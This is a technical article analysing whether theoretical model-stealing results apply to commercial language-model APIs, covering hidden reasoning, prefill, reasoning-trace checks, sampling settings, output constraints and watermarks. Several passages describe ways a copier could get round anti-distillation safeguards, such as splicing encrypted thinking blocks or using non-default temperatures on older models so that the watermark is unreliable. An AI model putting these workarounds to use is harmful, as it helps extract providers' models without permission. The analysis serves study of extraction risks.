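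In general, let s be the start of the answer and f the rest. The probability that the oracle has to reproduce is

p(f | x, s) = Σ p(r | x, s) × p(f | x, r, s).

By Bayes' rule, p(r | x, s) equals p(r | x) × p(s | x, r) / p(s | x), so it gives extra weight to traces r that make the chosen start s likely. Prefill uses p(r | x) instead, without that extra weight.

In the soup example, the resulting error is 0.24, which is 4,800 times the earlier allowance of 0.00005 per token for 1,000-token texts. Prefilling "Here is a" would cause almost no error, because those words are about equally likely after either trace. A definite answer is the worst case. Suppose a model, solving a math problem, arrives at 17 in 99 traces out of 100 and at 19 in the other one. Real replies that begin with "19" nearly all follow a trace that arrived at 19, and they go on to justify it, but a prefilled "19" would usually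 follow a trace that arrived at 17, and the model might well continue by correcting the number.

The prefilled answers also break the consistency rule of Kakade and colleagues. "Toast cumin" opens 37% of ordinary replies, but multiplying the chance of "Toast" (0.5) by the prefilled chance of "cumin" (0.5) gives 25%. Taking one token at a time would restore consistency, as it does for quoted text, but the copier would then be copying an assistant that starts its reasoning over before every word. That assistant might plan an Indian soup when choosing one ingredient and a French soup when choosing the next.

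### How hard it is to draw matching reasoning

Researchers who train reasoning models face the same problem. They have questions x with known answers y and want traces r that lead to those answers, so they need to sample from p(r | x, y).

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, explain why this is difficult. A language model generates text from left to right, so it can easily condition only on earlier text, but the trace must also fit the known answer that comes after it. The network can easily compute the joint probability of the question, a given trace and the answer. Generating a suitable trace token by token is much harder, because the right probability for each token depends on all the ways the trace could continue. Even a provider that owns the weights therefore couldn't offer exact prefill for visible answers with an ordinary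 run of the network.

Rejection sampling is still exact, because every reply that begins as required comes with a matching trace. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of it in a training method called TRICE, which stores one trace for each question. At each step, TRICE draws a new trace given only the question and replaces the stored one if the new trace leads to the correct answer. Successes take longer to find on harder questions.

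A copier can do the same through an ordinary chat endpoint, but hidden reasoning makes each failed attempt use more tokens. In the earlier case, a 20-token opening needs about a million attempts. Without hidden reasoning, the copier could cut off each reply at the first wrong token, after two tokens on average, so the attempts would take about two million tokens. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its first visible word, the same attempts take about a billion tokens.

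A provider might instead show the model the desired opening before it reasons. Zhou and colleagues do something similar in training. They start from a copy of the reasoning model and place a hint containing the answer between the question and the trace. The copy doesn't automatically produce the right distribution of traces, so they have to train it toward p(r | x, y). The remaining gap appears in their equations as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of hinted and correct traces. A model that sees the answer in advance may write a justification that it would rarely have produced if it had reached that answer without the hint.

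*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) describes the same two options from the trainer's side. The model can sample reasoning traces from the question alone, but these may fail to predict the target answer when the question is too hard for it. Traces sampled with the answer also visible are more relevant, but they follow a different distribution from the traces the model must later produce from the question alone.

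Hu and colleagues train a sampler to draw each trace in proportion to the joint probability that the network can compute. In a warm-up task, they asked a model for random whole numbers from 0 to 100. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001, which is roughly what a perfect sampler would show by chance in the 512,000 draws they plotted. So a trained sampler can be extremely accurate when there are 101 possible outputs and the correct distribution is known. Reasoning traces are much harder to sample accurately. According to Zhou and colleagues, a single trace may contain thousands of tokens, and probability ratios computed over sequences that long vary so much that they used a per-token average instead and accepted some bias. Accepting that bias is reasonable in training, but an oracle with a bias of unknown size can't support the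 theorem.

A provider could also draw several traces, weight each by the probability it gives to the requested opening, and pick one in proportion to the weights. In the soup example, doing this with ten traces gives "cumin" a probability of 0.729. That is much closer to the correct 0.74 than 0.50 is, but the error is still about 200 times the allowance. The method works best on openings that are very unlikely but about equally so after every trace, which are the ones discarding replies handles worst, because the weights are then nearly equal. A provider could probably offer a decent approximation this way, but it would be a new and costly feature, and bringing back ordinary prefill wouldn't supply it.

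### If the copier could read and write the reasoning

If the provider showed the full trace and let the caller write any part of it, the copier would have a true conditional sampling oracle for the pair (r, y). The network generates the trace and answer as one sequence of tokens, from left to right, so its next-token probabilities after any prefix, including one that ends in the middle of the trace, are the exact conditional probabilities.

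The copier could then learn to generate traces and answers together and delete the traces. If its full sequences are within 0.05 of the original's in total variation distance, so are its answers, because any event about the answer alone is also an event about the full sequence. This would be harder than copying a model that answers directly, because the sequence is longer. Adding 9,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer cuts the error allowed per token from 0.00005 to 0.000005. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so each tally would need about 100 times as many draws.

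If the full sequence of reasoning and answer has low rank, so do the visible answers. Take the probability table for the full sequence, cut at a point inside the answer, with all traces padded to the same length. Each row corresponds to one trace r followed by the start of an answer s. Hiding the trace replaces the rows that share s with their average, weighted by p(r | x, s), where x is the prompt. Averaging rows can't increase the rank, so Liu and Moitra's theorem also covers the visible answers, and the copier lacks only the access that the theorem requires. Hiding the trace may not preserve the structure that Golowich and colleagues study, because that structure concerns the logarithms of next-token probabilities, and hiding the trace averages the probabilities rather than their logarithms.

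The Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest to offering this access. Its *Thinking Mode* page describes an API that returns the reasoning as text alongside the answer. *Chat Completions API* documents a beta feature that lets the caller write both the reasoning and the start of the answer. A copier can therefore pair any reasoning with any opening and sample what follows. To meet the theorem's requirements in full, the copier would also need the model to continue reasoning that the caller left unfinished. DeepSeek has been unusually permissive about copying. According to an older page, *Reasoning Model*, users of its deepseek-reasoner model could view, display and distill the model's reasoning.

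If the copier could see the reasoning but not write it, that access would do less to meet the theorem's requirements. The copier could collect complete pairs of traces and answers, which are excellent material for distillation, but it would be sampling passively again.

### Which models always reason

Callers can avoid the hidden trace by turning reasoning off on models that allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer allow this on their strongest models.

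| Models | Can the caller turn reasoning off? | Reasoning the caller can read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Opus 5.5 | No | A summary, on request |
| Claude Opus 5; Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort settings | A summary, on request |
| GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | A summary, on request |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | A summary, where the model supports it |
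| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | No | A summary |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | The full text |

The Claude rows come from Anthropic's *Thinking*, which also lists the restricted Mythos models among those that always reason. "Always" here means that the caller cannot turn reasoning off. The newer Claude models use adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to reason and may skip reasoning on a simple request. The formula above covers this case, because r can be an empty trace.

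OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the GPT-6 models that accept a reasoning effort of "none", and GPT-6 Astra is not among them. OpenAI says the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also rejects that setting. Google Cloud states the same restriction for its older Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro models.

Where an API lets users turn reasoning off, a copier who does so gets a different distribution, which Zhou and colleagues distinguish from the average over reasoning traces. Its answers are likely to be worse on difficult problems. Because prefill on Claude Haiku 4.5 works only with reasoning off, the copier gets exact conditional probabilities only for answers Haiku gives without reasoning first.

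A copier can't use the summaries in place of the traces. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes them as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. Anthropic has a different model write them, and the model that answers never receives the summary. A summary may reveal that the model chose the Indian soup, which would help a copier sort the replies it has collected, but it doesn't let the copier choose the trace. To keep the model's earlier reasoning in a long conversation, a developer sends back an encrypted copy, which Anthropic's server decrypts. If the readable field came back empty, the server ignores any text the developer adds to it.

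OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning and supplies encrypted items for later requests, but it reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. In the soup example, that number could reveal the trace if French plans always ran longer, but real traces are too varied to identify from a token count.

### Reasoning left over from earlier turns

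Hidden reasoning also weakens the copier's control over longer conversations, where it could invent every turn up to the latest message. Suppose a user gets the soup recipe and then asks for a wine to go with it. If the model's input still contains the reasoning behind the recipe, the choice of wine may depend on considerations that aren't in the recipe. A copier that types out the same question and recipe doesn't supply that reasoning. To reproduce the real conversation, it would need a trace that matches the recipe, which is the same problem as before, one turn earlier.

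This matters only if the provider keeps old traces in the model's input. Anthropic's API removes them from ordinary conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with older Opus and Sonnet models, so an invented history gives those models the same input as a real one. For Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, and all Fable models, the API keeps old traces if the developer sends them back, as Anthropic recommends. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6, whose models reuse reasoning from earlier turns by default. DeepSeek ignores old reasoning unless the model used a tool, such as a weather lookup, in between.

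A copier might try to get around this by collecting encrypted traces from real conversations and placing them in conversations of its own design. Liu and Moitra's algorithm requires this kind of splicing. Anthropic now blocks it with a feature called preserved thinking, which it introduced alongside Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The API ties each encrypted trace, or thinking block, to the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, developers should only add to a conversation. If they change anything before a block and send the block back, the request can fail.

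The rule doesn't yet cover every account. According to Anthropic's help center article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, it applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic says the rule is meant to make it harder for others to train models on Claude's capabilities without permission. It gave no such reason for withdrawing prefill.

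By default, an affected request returns an error, which wastes a copier's query but does no other harm. The developer can instead have the API drop the mismatched blocks, in which case the model answers without them and the response lists the removed blocks. This is riskier for a copier, because the answer then comes from the distribution for a conversation without that reasoning, and a copier who didn't check the list would record the answer as a sample for the original conversation.

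Even an unedited block may not work. Each Claude model can read blocks from only some of the others, and blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If a block violates either restriction, the API drops it without returning an error.

OpenAI has a comparable check, which it describes as one of its safeguards against distillation. Starting with GPT-6.2, the API removes a reasoning item if the caller has inserted or edited content before it. Deleting a whole earlier item doesn't by itself trigger the removal, so OpenAI's callers can change the prefix slightly more freely than Anthropic's can.

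These checks restrict the copier less than the hidden reasoning does. They don't affect a request with a single question, which contains no earlier trace. In conversations without tools, Anthropic also lets developers leave out the old thinking blocks, and a copier that does so can rewrite the visible messages freely. The checks do prevent the copier from combining genuine hidden reasoning with a history it chose. This matters most for agents, whose tool calls depend on reasoning that the developer has to send back intact. Even without the checks, the copier couldn't have run the algorithm on those traces, because it receives them only in encrypted form and can't tally their tokens.

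## Temperature, top-p truncation, output constraints and watermarks

When a copier sends a prefix, a true conditional sampling oracle draws tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities. A commercial server may change those probabilities first, by favoring likely tokens, dropping unlikely ones, blocking tokens that would break a required format, or using a secret key to influence the draw. The stealing guarantee holds after such a change if the altered distribution still has low rank or if the copier can reverse the change.

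### Temperature and truncation

Suppose the model gives token i the probability p_i after some prefix. With a temperature τ above zero, the server samples from

q_i = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ), summed over all tokens j.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the server squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1, which favors likely tokens. Temperatures above 1 make the distribution flatter, and as the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1.

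Top-k truncation keeps the k likeliest tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way, if K is the set of tokens that remain,

q_i = p_i / Σ p_j, summed over the tokens j in K,

and every token outside K gets probability zero. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, explain why developers came to prefer top-p. A single k suits some steps badly, because the model's distribution is nearly flat at some points in a text and sharply peaked at others.

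If the provider keeps these settings constant and lets the copier submit any prefix, the API is still an exact conditional sampling oracle, but for the distribution these settings produce rather than the model's original one. The server alters the next-token probabilities by the same rule after every prefix, so the altered probabilities multiply into one distribution over whole texts, and each answer is a sample from that distribution conditioned on the prefix. Liu and Moitra's theorem therefore needs the altered distribution to have low rank, which the original model's low rank doesn't guarantee.

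One example has three prefixes and a vocabulary of three tokens. In the table of original probabilities, with one row per prefix, the third row is the average of the first two, so the table has rank 2.

| Prefix | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
| Second | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.022, 0.196, 0.783 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 |
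| Third | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.265, 0.265, 0.471 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Rank | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At temperature 0.5, the average of the first two rows is (0.340, 0.216, 0.444), which doesn't equal the third row, and no other weighted average of them does either. This temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, and the square of an average isn't the average of the squares. With top-p at 0.75, two tokens are enough to reach the threshold after the first and second prefixes. After the third prefix, the two most likely tokens add up to only 0.7, so top-p keeps all three.

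A rise in rank from 2 to 3 would make copying only slightly harder, because the resources the theorem requires are polynomial in the rank. For a single next token, the rank at temperature 0.5 also has an upper limit. Squaring every entry of a table of rank S gives a table of rank at most S(S + 1)/2, and rescaling a row doesn't change the rank. For S = 2 the limit is 3, which the example reaches.

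This limit doesn't hold for longer continuations, because the server rescales the probabilities at every token. The factor it divides by at the fifth token, for example, depends on the prefix and the first four tokens of the continuation. These factors differ across the entries of a row, so they don't cancel, and the rank can grow with the length of the continuation. The limit of S(S + 1)/2 would still hold if the server squared the probabilities of whole continuations and rescaled once at the end.

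### When the alteration is harmless

A model avoids this problem if its prefixes fall into a small number of groups, and all prefixes in a group have exactly the same distribution over continuations. Temperature and truncation depend only on next-token probabilities, so they affect two prefixes in the same group identically at every step. The number of distinct rows therefore can't increase, and the rank can't exceed that number.

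The noisy parity model from earlier belongs to this class, and truncation actually makes it easier to copy. With top-p at 0.8, both values of an ordinary bit survive, since neither reaches 0.8 alone, but only the correct check bit, with its probability of 0.9, survives. The noise was the whole reason for the difficulty. Without it, each text gives one reliable linear equation about the secret subset, and a copier can solve the 1,000-bit version from a few more than 1,000 passively collected texts, without choosing a single prefix. (The result would be a copy of the truncated model, which never makes the original's 10% of errors.)

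Models with finitely many groups of prefixes are called probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs). Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, studied how to learn them when truncation or an output constraint has set some probabilities to zero. Older algorithms waste time distinguishing prefixes by continuations that these zeros make impossible. The new algorithm, Omit-Zero, compares two prefixes only on continuations that can follow them. They proved that it recovers the smallest automaton equivalent to the target, and on large random automata it ran about 24 times as fast as a standard method.

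They also give an example in which truncation changes more than word choice. A small automaton writes strings of a's and b's. Seventy percent of its strings begin with b, and after that first b the automaton stops with probability 0.2 at each step. Since a and b are both more likely than stopping, top-2 truncation removes the option to stop, and no string that begins with b ever ends. An API would cut such a string off at the API's length limit.

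Each Omit-Zero query returns a full next-token distribution, so the algorithm doesn't remove the need for a sampling oracle. Carrasco and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, a small open model, with a hand-written automaton restricting its output. Nobody expects a small automaton to represent an unrestricted commercial model, so the effect of truncation on rank remains a concern for those models.

### What a copier can reverse

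A copier that knows the temperature can recover the original distribution, so the altered one doesn't need to have low rank. It tallies the next tokens after a prefix, raises each estimated probability to the power τ and rescales. At temperature 0.5 this means taking square roots, which turns (0.658, 0.237, 0.105) back into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The copier can then simulate the original oracle by drawing a token from the corrected probabilities, appending it to the prefix and tallying again. For any constant temperature above zero, the number of extra queries is polynomial, so the guarantee for the original model still holds.

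The copier may still need many extra queries. Suppose one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, and the copier wants to estimate the smaller probability to within about 10%. At temperature 1, this takes about 10,000 draws. At temperature 0.5, the rare token appears about once in 9,800 draws, so the copier needs about 245,000 draws. At temperatures very close to zero, the rare token practically never appears.

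Truncation can't be reversed like this. After the first prefix in the table, the copier would see the first two tokens in the correct 5:3 ratio, but it would learn only upper limits on the third token's probability. If it knows that top-p is 0.95, it knows that the missing tokens together have at most 5% of the probability and that none of them is more likely than the least likely token that still appears.

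Even five percent adds up over a text. If truncation removes an average of 2% of the probability at each step, the untruncated model would generate 1,000 tokens without using a removed token about twice in a billion texts. The truncated model never uses one, so the total variation distance between the two is almost 1. By the theorem's standard, a perfect copy of the truncated API would be a very bad copy of the model behind it. Most copiers wouldn't mind, since customers see only the truncated version, and the missing tokens are mostly ones the provider didn't want them to see.

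Temperature does even less harm to logit rank, the structure that modern models approximately have. Golowich and colleagues define a mean-centered logit as the logarithm of a token's probability minus the average logarithm over the whole vocabulary. Temperature divides every logarithm by τ and adds a constant for each prefix. Centering removes the constant, so every mean-centered logit is divided by τ, which doesn't change the rank of the table of logits. For example, the mean-centered logits after the first prefix in the table are 0.476, −0.035 and −0.441, and at temperature 0.5 they become 0.951, −0.070 and −0.881. Truncation, however, makes the logarithms of the dropped tokens minus infinity. The average over the vocabulary is then also minus infinity, and the definition no longer works.

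### Working out hidden settings

A copier has to know a setting before it can reverse its effect. In 2023, when API providers and companies building on them used many different sampling methods, two groups showed that outsiders could often identify the settings in use.

*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) detects truncation by counting the different answers to a repeated prompt. A prompt for a random noun should produce thousands of different words, so if repeated requests produce only 40, the server is probably truncating. To tell top-k from top-p, the paper compares two prompts with very different numbers of plausible answers, such as adverbs and months. Top-k allows the same number of tokens after both, while top-p usually allows many more adverbs than months.

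The counting doesn't take long. If 40 tokens are equally likely, a caller sees all of them after about 171 draws on average. Ippolito and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated systems for each of several open models, with k chosen at random between 1 and 500, and the average error was between 0.9 and 2.3 tokens. Estimating p is harder, because the caller has to know how likely the tokens were before truncation. Ippolito and colleagues used another model's probabilities as a reference, and the estimates got worse when that model differed from the one being tested.

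On ChatGPT, four prompts gave estimates of p from 0.74 to 0.86, with an average of 0.81. Asked to roll a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. This is weak evidence about the setting, because a chat model may assign much higher probability to some numbers even without truncation, and outsiders could not check the estimates. Ippolito and colleagues also mention that a server might reuse stored answers, send requests to different models at random, or use different settings for different prompts. Settings that vary by prompt would be worse for a copier than any single setting. If the server chose its settings from the original prompt and kept them for the whole answer, the second token of an answer and the first token after a lengthened prefix could be sampled under different rules, and the probabilities would no longer multiply consistently.

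Naseh and colleagues assumed more access and got more precise results. Their attacker knows the model's original probabilities for the two most likely tokens, which GPT-3's API reported at the time. Only temperature changes the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens that survive truncation. In the table, the original ratio of the first two tokens is 5 to 3, and a temperature of 0.5 squares it to 25 to 9. Dividing the logarithm of the original ratio by the logarithm of the new one gives the temperature. They inferred the sampling method and its settings for four versions of GPT-3 at a cost of $0.80 to $40. They did this on test systems they had set up themselves, not on other companies' products.

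A copier can't determine the temperature from any number of samples without knowing something about the original probabilities. A model sampled at temperature 0.5 has exactly the same output distribution as a different model with sharper next-token probabilities sampled at temperature 1. A copier who only wants to reproduce the service doesn't need to tell the two apart.

### Schemas and grammars

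Many APIs can force an answer into a format, such as a list of fields that another program can read. They usually do this with a mask, which at each step gives zero probability to tokens that can no longer lead to a valid answer and rescales the rest. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, show how far the resulting distribution can be from the model's own distribution over valid answers.

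In their example, a model writes five random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. If we sampled without a mask and discarded the invalid strings, each of the 17 valid strings, including 00000, would have probability 1/17. With a mask, the first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because both can lead to a valid string. If it is 0, the mask forces the other four bits to be 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.44.

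A mask allows a token if any valid ending can follow it, however unlikely the model was to reach that ending. To get the right distribution, the server would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model, continuing from that token, would produce a valid answer. In the example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the correct odds of 1 to 16. For a real model and grammar, nobody can compute this chance exactly in a reasonable time.

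Researchers have found ways to approximate the correct distribution. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes one called ASAp, which draws repeated samples and lowers the probability of beginnings found to have no valid ending. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model in advance to estimate the chance of a valid ending, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. Averaged over their test grammars, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under plain masking. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

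A copier can avoid all this by not requesting a format. If it does request one, plain masking and corrections trained in advance both give it one consistent distribution, as temperature does. A method like ASAp could be a problem if the server reused what it learned from earlier requests, because the probabilities would change while the copier was still counting samples.

If a finite-state machine with m states can check whether a text is valid, conditioning on the whole answer being valid multiplies the rank by at most m. This limit does not hold for masking, because masking rescales the probabilities at every token, as temperature does.

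Format constraints may partly restore the copier's ability to choose how a reply begins. Suppose a schema's first field allows only the value "Fry the onions in the oil until", and its second field allows free text. The mask forces the model to write the first field as given, and the model then writes the second with those words already in its own reply. This is close to the assistant prefill that Anthropic withdrew, and masking causes no distortion here because only one beginning is valid. It isn't an exact replacement, because the punctuation and the name of the second field come between the fragment and its continuation, and the provider may show the schema to the model, which changes the prompt. On models that always reason, the hidden trace also comes first, and the server doesn't choose it to match the forced words. A provider that wants to prevent callers from choosing the start of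 a reply would have to examine its schema feature too.

### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that lets anyone with a secret key test whether a particular model wrote a text. Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, makes this pattern by changing how the server draws each token. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the steps:

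1. The server combines the secret key with the last few tokens (four in their experiments) to compute a seed.
2. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and a fresh set of scores for each round of a tournament.
3. The server draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, after any temperature and truncation, and pairs them off.
4. In each pair the token with the higher score goes on to the next round, with ties broken at random. The last token left is the output.

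To detect the watermark, someone with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether the text's tokens score higher than chance would predict.

Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "gray" a probability of 0.5 each after "The weather today was cold and", and the tournament has one round. For a quarter of all seeds, only "overcast" scores 1, so it wins unless both candidates are "gray", and its probability is 0.75. For another quarter, only "gray" scores 1, and the probability of "overcast" is 0.25. For the remaining half, the two words score the same, and the probability stays at 0.5. The average over seeds is exactly 0.5. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the average matches the model's original probabilities for any distribution, as long as every match has two competitors, and they call such a watermark non-distortionary.

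A copier who repeats the query never gets that average. The key and the last four tokens are the same each time, so the seed is too. If that seed favors "overcast", the word's observed frequency approaches 0.75, and more requests don't correct it. Because the draws share one hidden random choice, they lack the independence that the oracle's definition requires. An error of 0.25 in a next-token probability is 5,000 times the allowance calculated earlier for 1,000-token texts. With 30 rounds, the number Dathathri and colleagues generally used, the seed nearly determines most choices between two equally likely words.

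The copier could copy the watermarked model instead. If the key stays constant, the watermarked model defines a single consistent distribution, so the API could still be an exact oracle for it. But the low-rank assumption then looks very doubtful. Two prefixes with the same distribution over continuations under the original model have different distributions under the watermark if their last four tokens differ, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10^18 possible groups of four. The function that computes the seeds is also designed to look random to anyone without the key.

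A reliably detectable watermark must put a large distance between the watermarked model and the original. If a detector flags 95% of watermarked texts of a given length and 1% of unwatermarked texts, the probability of being flagged differs by 0.94 between the two models, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.94. A copy within 0.05 of the original therefore can't also be within 0.05 of the watermarked version.

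Readers don't notice the watermark. Google compared about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot with and without it, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points, which is well within chance. The watermark prevents the exact tallies used in the proofs, but watermarked answers are probably about as useful for distillation as any others.

One option in the method would partly undo the damage. To avoid repeated biases, the server can switch the watermark off whenever the same four tokens have already appeared. Dathathri and colleagues applied this rule only within a single response in most of their experiments. If a server applied it across all responses, only the first of 10,000 identical queries would get a biased first token, and the copier's tally would be nearly correct. The watermark would also be somewhat harder to detect.

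Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026) announced that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The first were Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1. Anthropic has since extended the watermark to older models, and it applies worldwide, including on other companies' cloud platforms.

Anthropic has explained the principle of its watermark but few details. Its announcement describes a key and "a few words that come before", which together replace the ordinary source of randomness. It doesn't give the number of words or tournament rounds, or say whether the key ever changes. Whether the key changes matters most to a copier, because if the server picked at random from many keys, repeated draws would average out the bias. Detection would then be harder, since the detector would have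 to try every key.

### Providers are removing the settings

Until 2026, callers could usually set the temperature and top-p. According to AI Beat (2026), a technology blog, Anthropic began withdrawing these controls with Claude Opus 4.7 in April because it considered them a poor way to control a model's behavior and prompting more reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 followed on June 30 and returns an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library dropped the three parameters in August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three.

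In its instructions for the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". Callers can therefore use these controls only for answers that the model gives without reasoning first, and cannot use them at all on GPT-6 Astra and the other GPT-6 models that always reason.

This does little to stop a copier. Someone who wants a model's true distribution would choose temperature 1 and no truncation anyway, so if the provider has locked in those values, the copier gets what it would have asked for. If the provider applies a different temperature, or truncates without saying so, the API is an oracle for an altered distribution, with the consequences described above. But those values would alter the distribution even if callers could see them.

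The copier does lose one useful tool, because a high temperature makes rare tokens easier to measure. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one has probability 0.0001. Measuring that probability to within about 10% takes a million draws at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the rare token comes up about 1% of the time, and around 40,000 draws are enough. The copier then squares the estimated probabilities and rescales them to get the original ones. The saving would be smaller with a large vocabulary, because a high temperature also makes thousands of other rare tokens more likely.

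Middlemen can make the change harder to notice. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores the three settings for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A copier who asked for temperature 0.5 and then took square roots to reverse it would distort probabilities that were already right, turning (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.415, 0.322, 0.263).

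Some older Claude models still accept non-default sampling settings. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six, including Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and warns that their text may not reliably carry the watermark under such settings. A copier could request a temperature of 0.99 from one of these models and might get answers without a reliable watermark. This temperature hardly changes the probabilities, and the change is easy to reverse. The copier could also combine this with prefill on Haiku 4.5.

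## Token probabilities and what sampling cannot replace

A copier who receives only text has to estimate probabilities by counting how often each token appears. Some APIs have reported probabilities directly, and the stealing theorem whose assumptions come closest to describing modern models depends on them.

That theorem uses a logit oracle. The copier can submit any prefix, and the oracle returns the log probability of every next token. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each query returns 100,000 numbers, most of them for tokens the model would almost never write. Golowich and colleagues proved that a copier can use polynomially many of these queries to build a close copy of any model whose logit rank is approximately low.

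### What low logit rank means

Logit rank is defined using a table much like the one for ordinary rank. Each row is a prefix, and each column is a continuation plus one more token. The entry is the mean-centered logit of that last token after the prefix and the continuation. A model has logit rank d if every such table has rank at most d. Such a model is equivalent to a machine with a state of d numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix, and the logits for the next token are a linear function of the state.

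Modern models' rows of probabilities hardly overlap, so the models don't have low ordinary rank. Taking logarithms avoids this problem. If "cumin" has a probability of one in a billion after the tax letter, the natural logarithm of that probability is about −21, an ordinary number that can fit a pattern.

The network's design explains part of the pattern. The last layer of a typical model multiplies a vector of h numbers by a fixed matrix to produce the logits, and h is usually a few thousand. A table that covers only the next token therefore has rank at most h. The design does not guarantee a low rank for longer continuations, so researchers have to measure it.

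In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that a wide range of modern models have approximately low logit rank. They could also generate a reply to one prompt from a weighted combination of the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

### How far the evidence falls short of the theorem

In their later paper, Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b, a small open model. They used 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations, each 1 to 20 tokens long, and approximated the resulting logit table with tables of rank d, for d from 5 to 500. The average error per entry fell roughly as d^−0.1. Tables with a half or a quarter of the entries gave almost the same errors, which suggests that the pattern would hold for larger tables.

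With an exponent of −0.1, the error falls by only 37% from rank 5 to rank 500, and halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times as large. Golowich and colleagues warn that their theorem is useful only if the error is below d^−9.5, a limit that shrinks by a factor of 10^19 between ranks 5 and 500.

The full condition is even stricter because it includes the text length T raised to the 31st power. For texts of only 20 tokens, this factor alone pushes the allowed error below 10^−40. Commercial servers don't compute logits nearly that precisely. Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred from the API's outputs that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit number format called BF16 (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*). Between 16 and 32, this format can represent only multiples of 0.125.

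On this evidence, the theorem doesn't cover OLMo2-1b, let alone a commercial model. Its large exponents may come from the proof rather than the problem, and Golowich and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could remove the dependence on d. They also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. The rank-4,000 copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper."

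### Why samples don't give the same information

Golowich and colleagues use a small example to show what goes wrong when a copier tries to estimate the logits by tallying samples, as in Liu and Moitra's algorithm. The example has two distributions over two tokens, one with logits (M, 0) and the other with logits (M, M/2), where M is large.

If M is 40, the second token has a probability of about 4 × 10^−18 in one distribution and 2 × 10^−9 in the other. A million draws from either will almost certainly produce the first token every time, so the copier can't tell them apart. Dividing all the logits by 40 gives (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), which raises the second token's probability to 0.27 in one distribution and 0.38 in the other.

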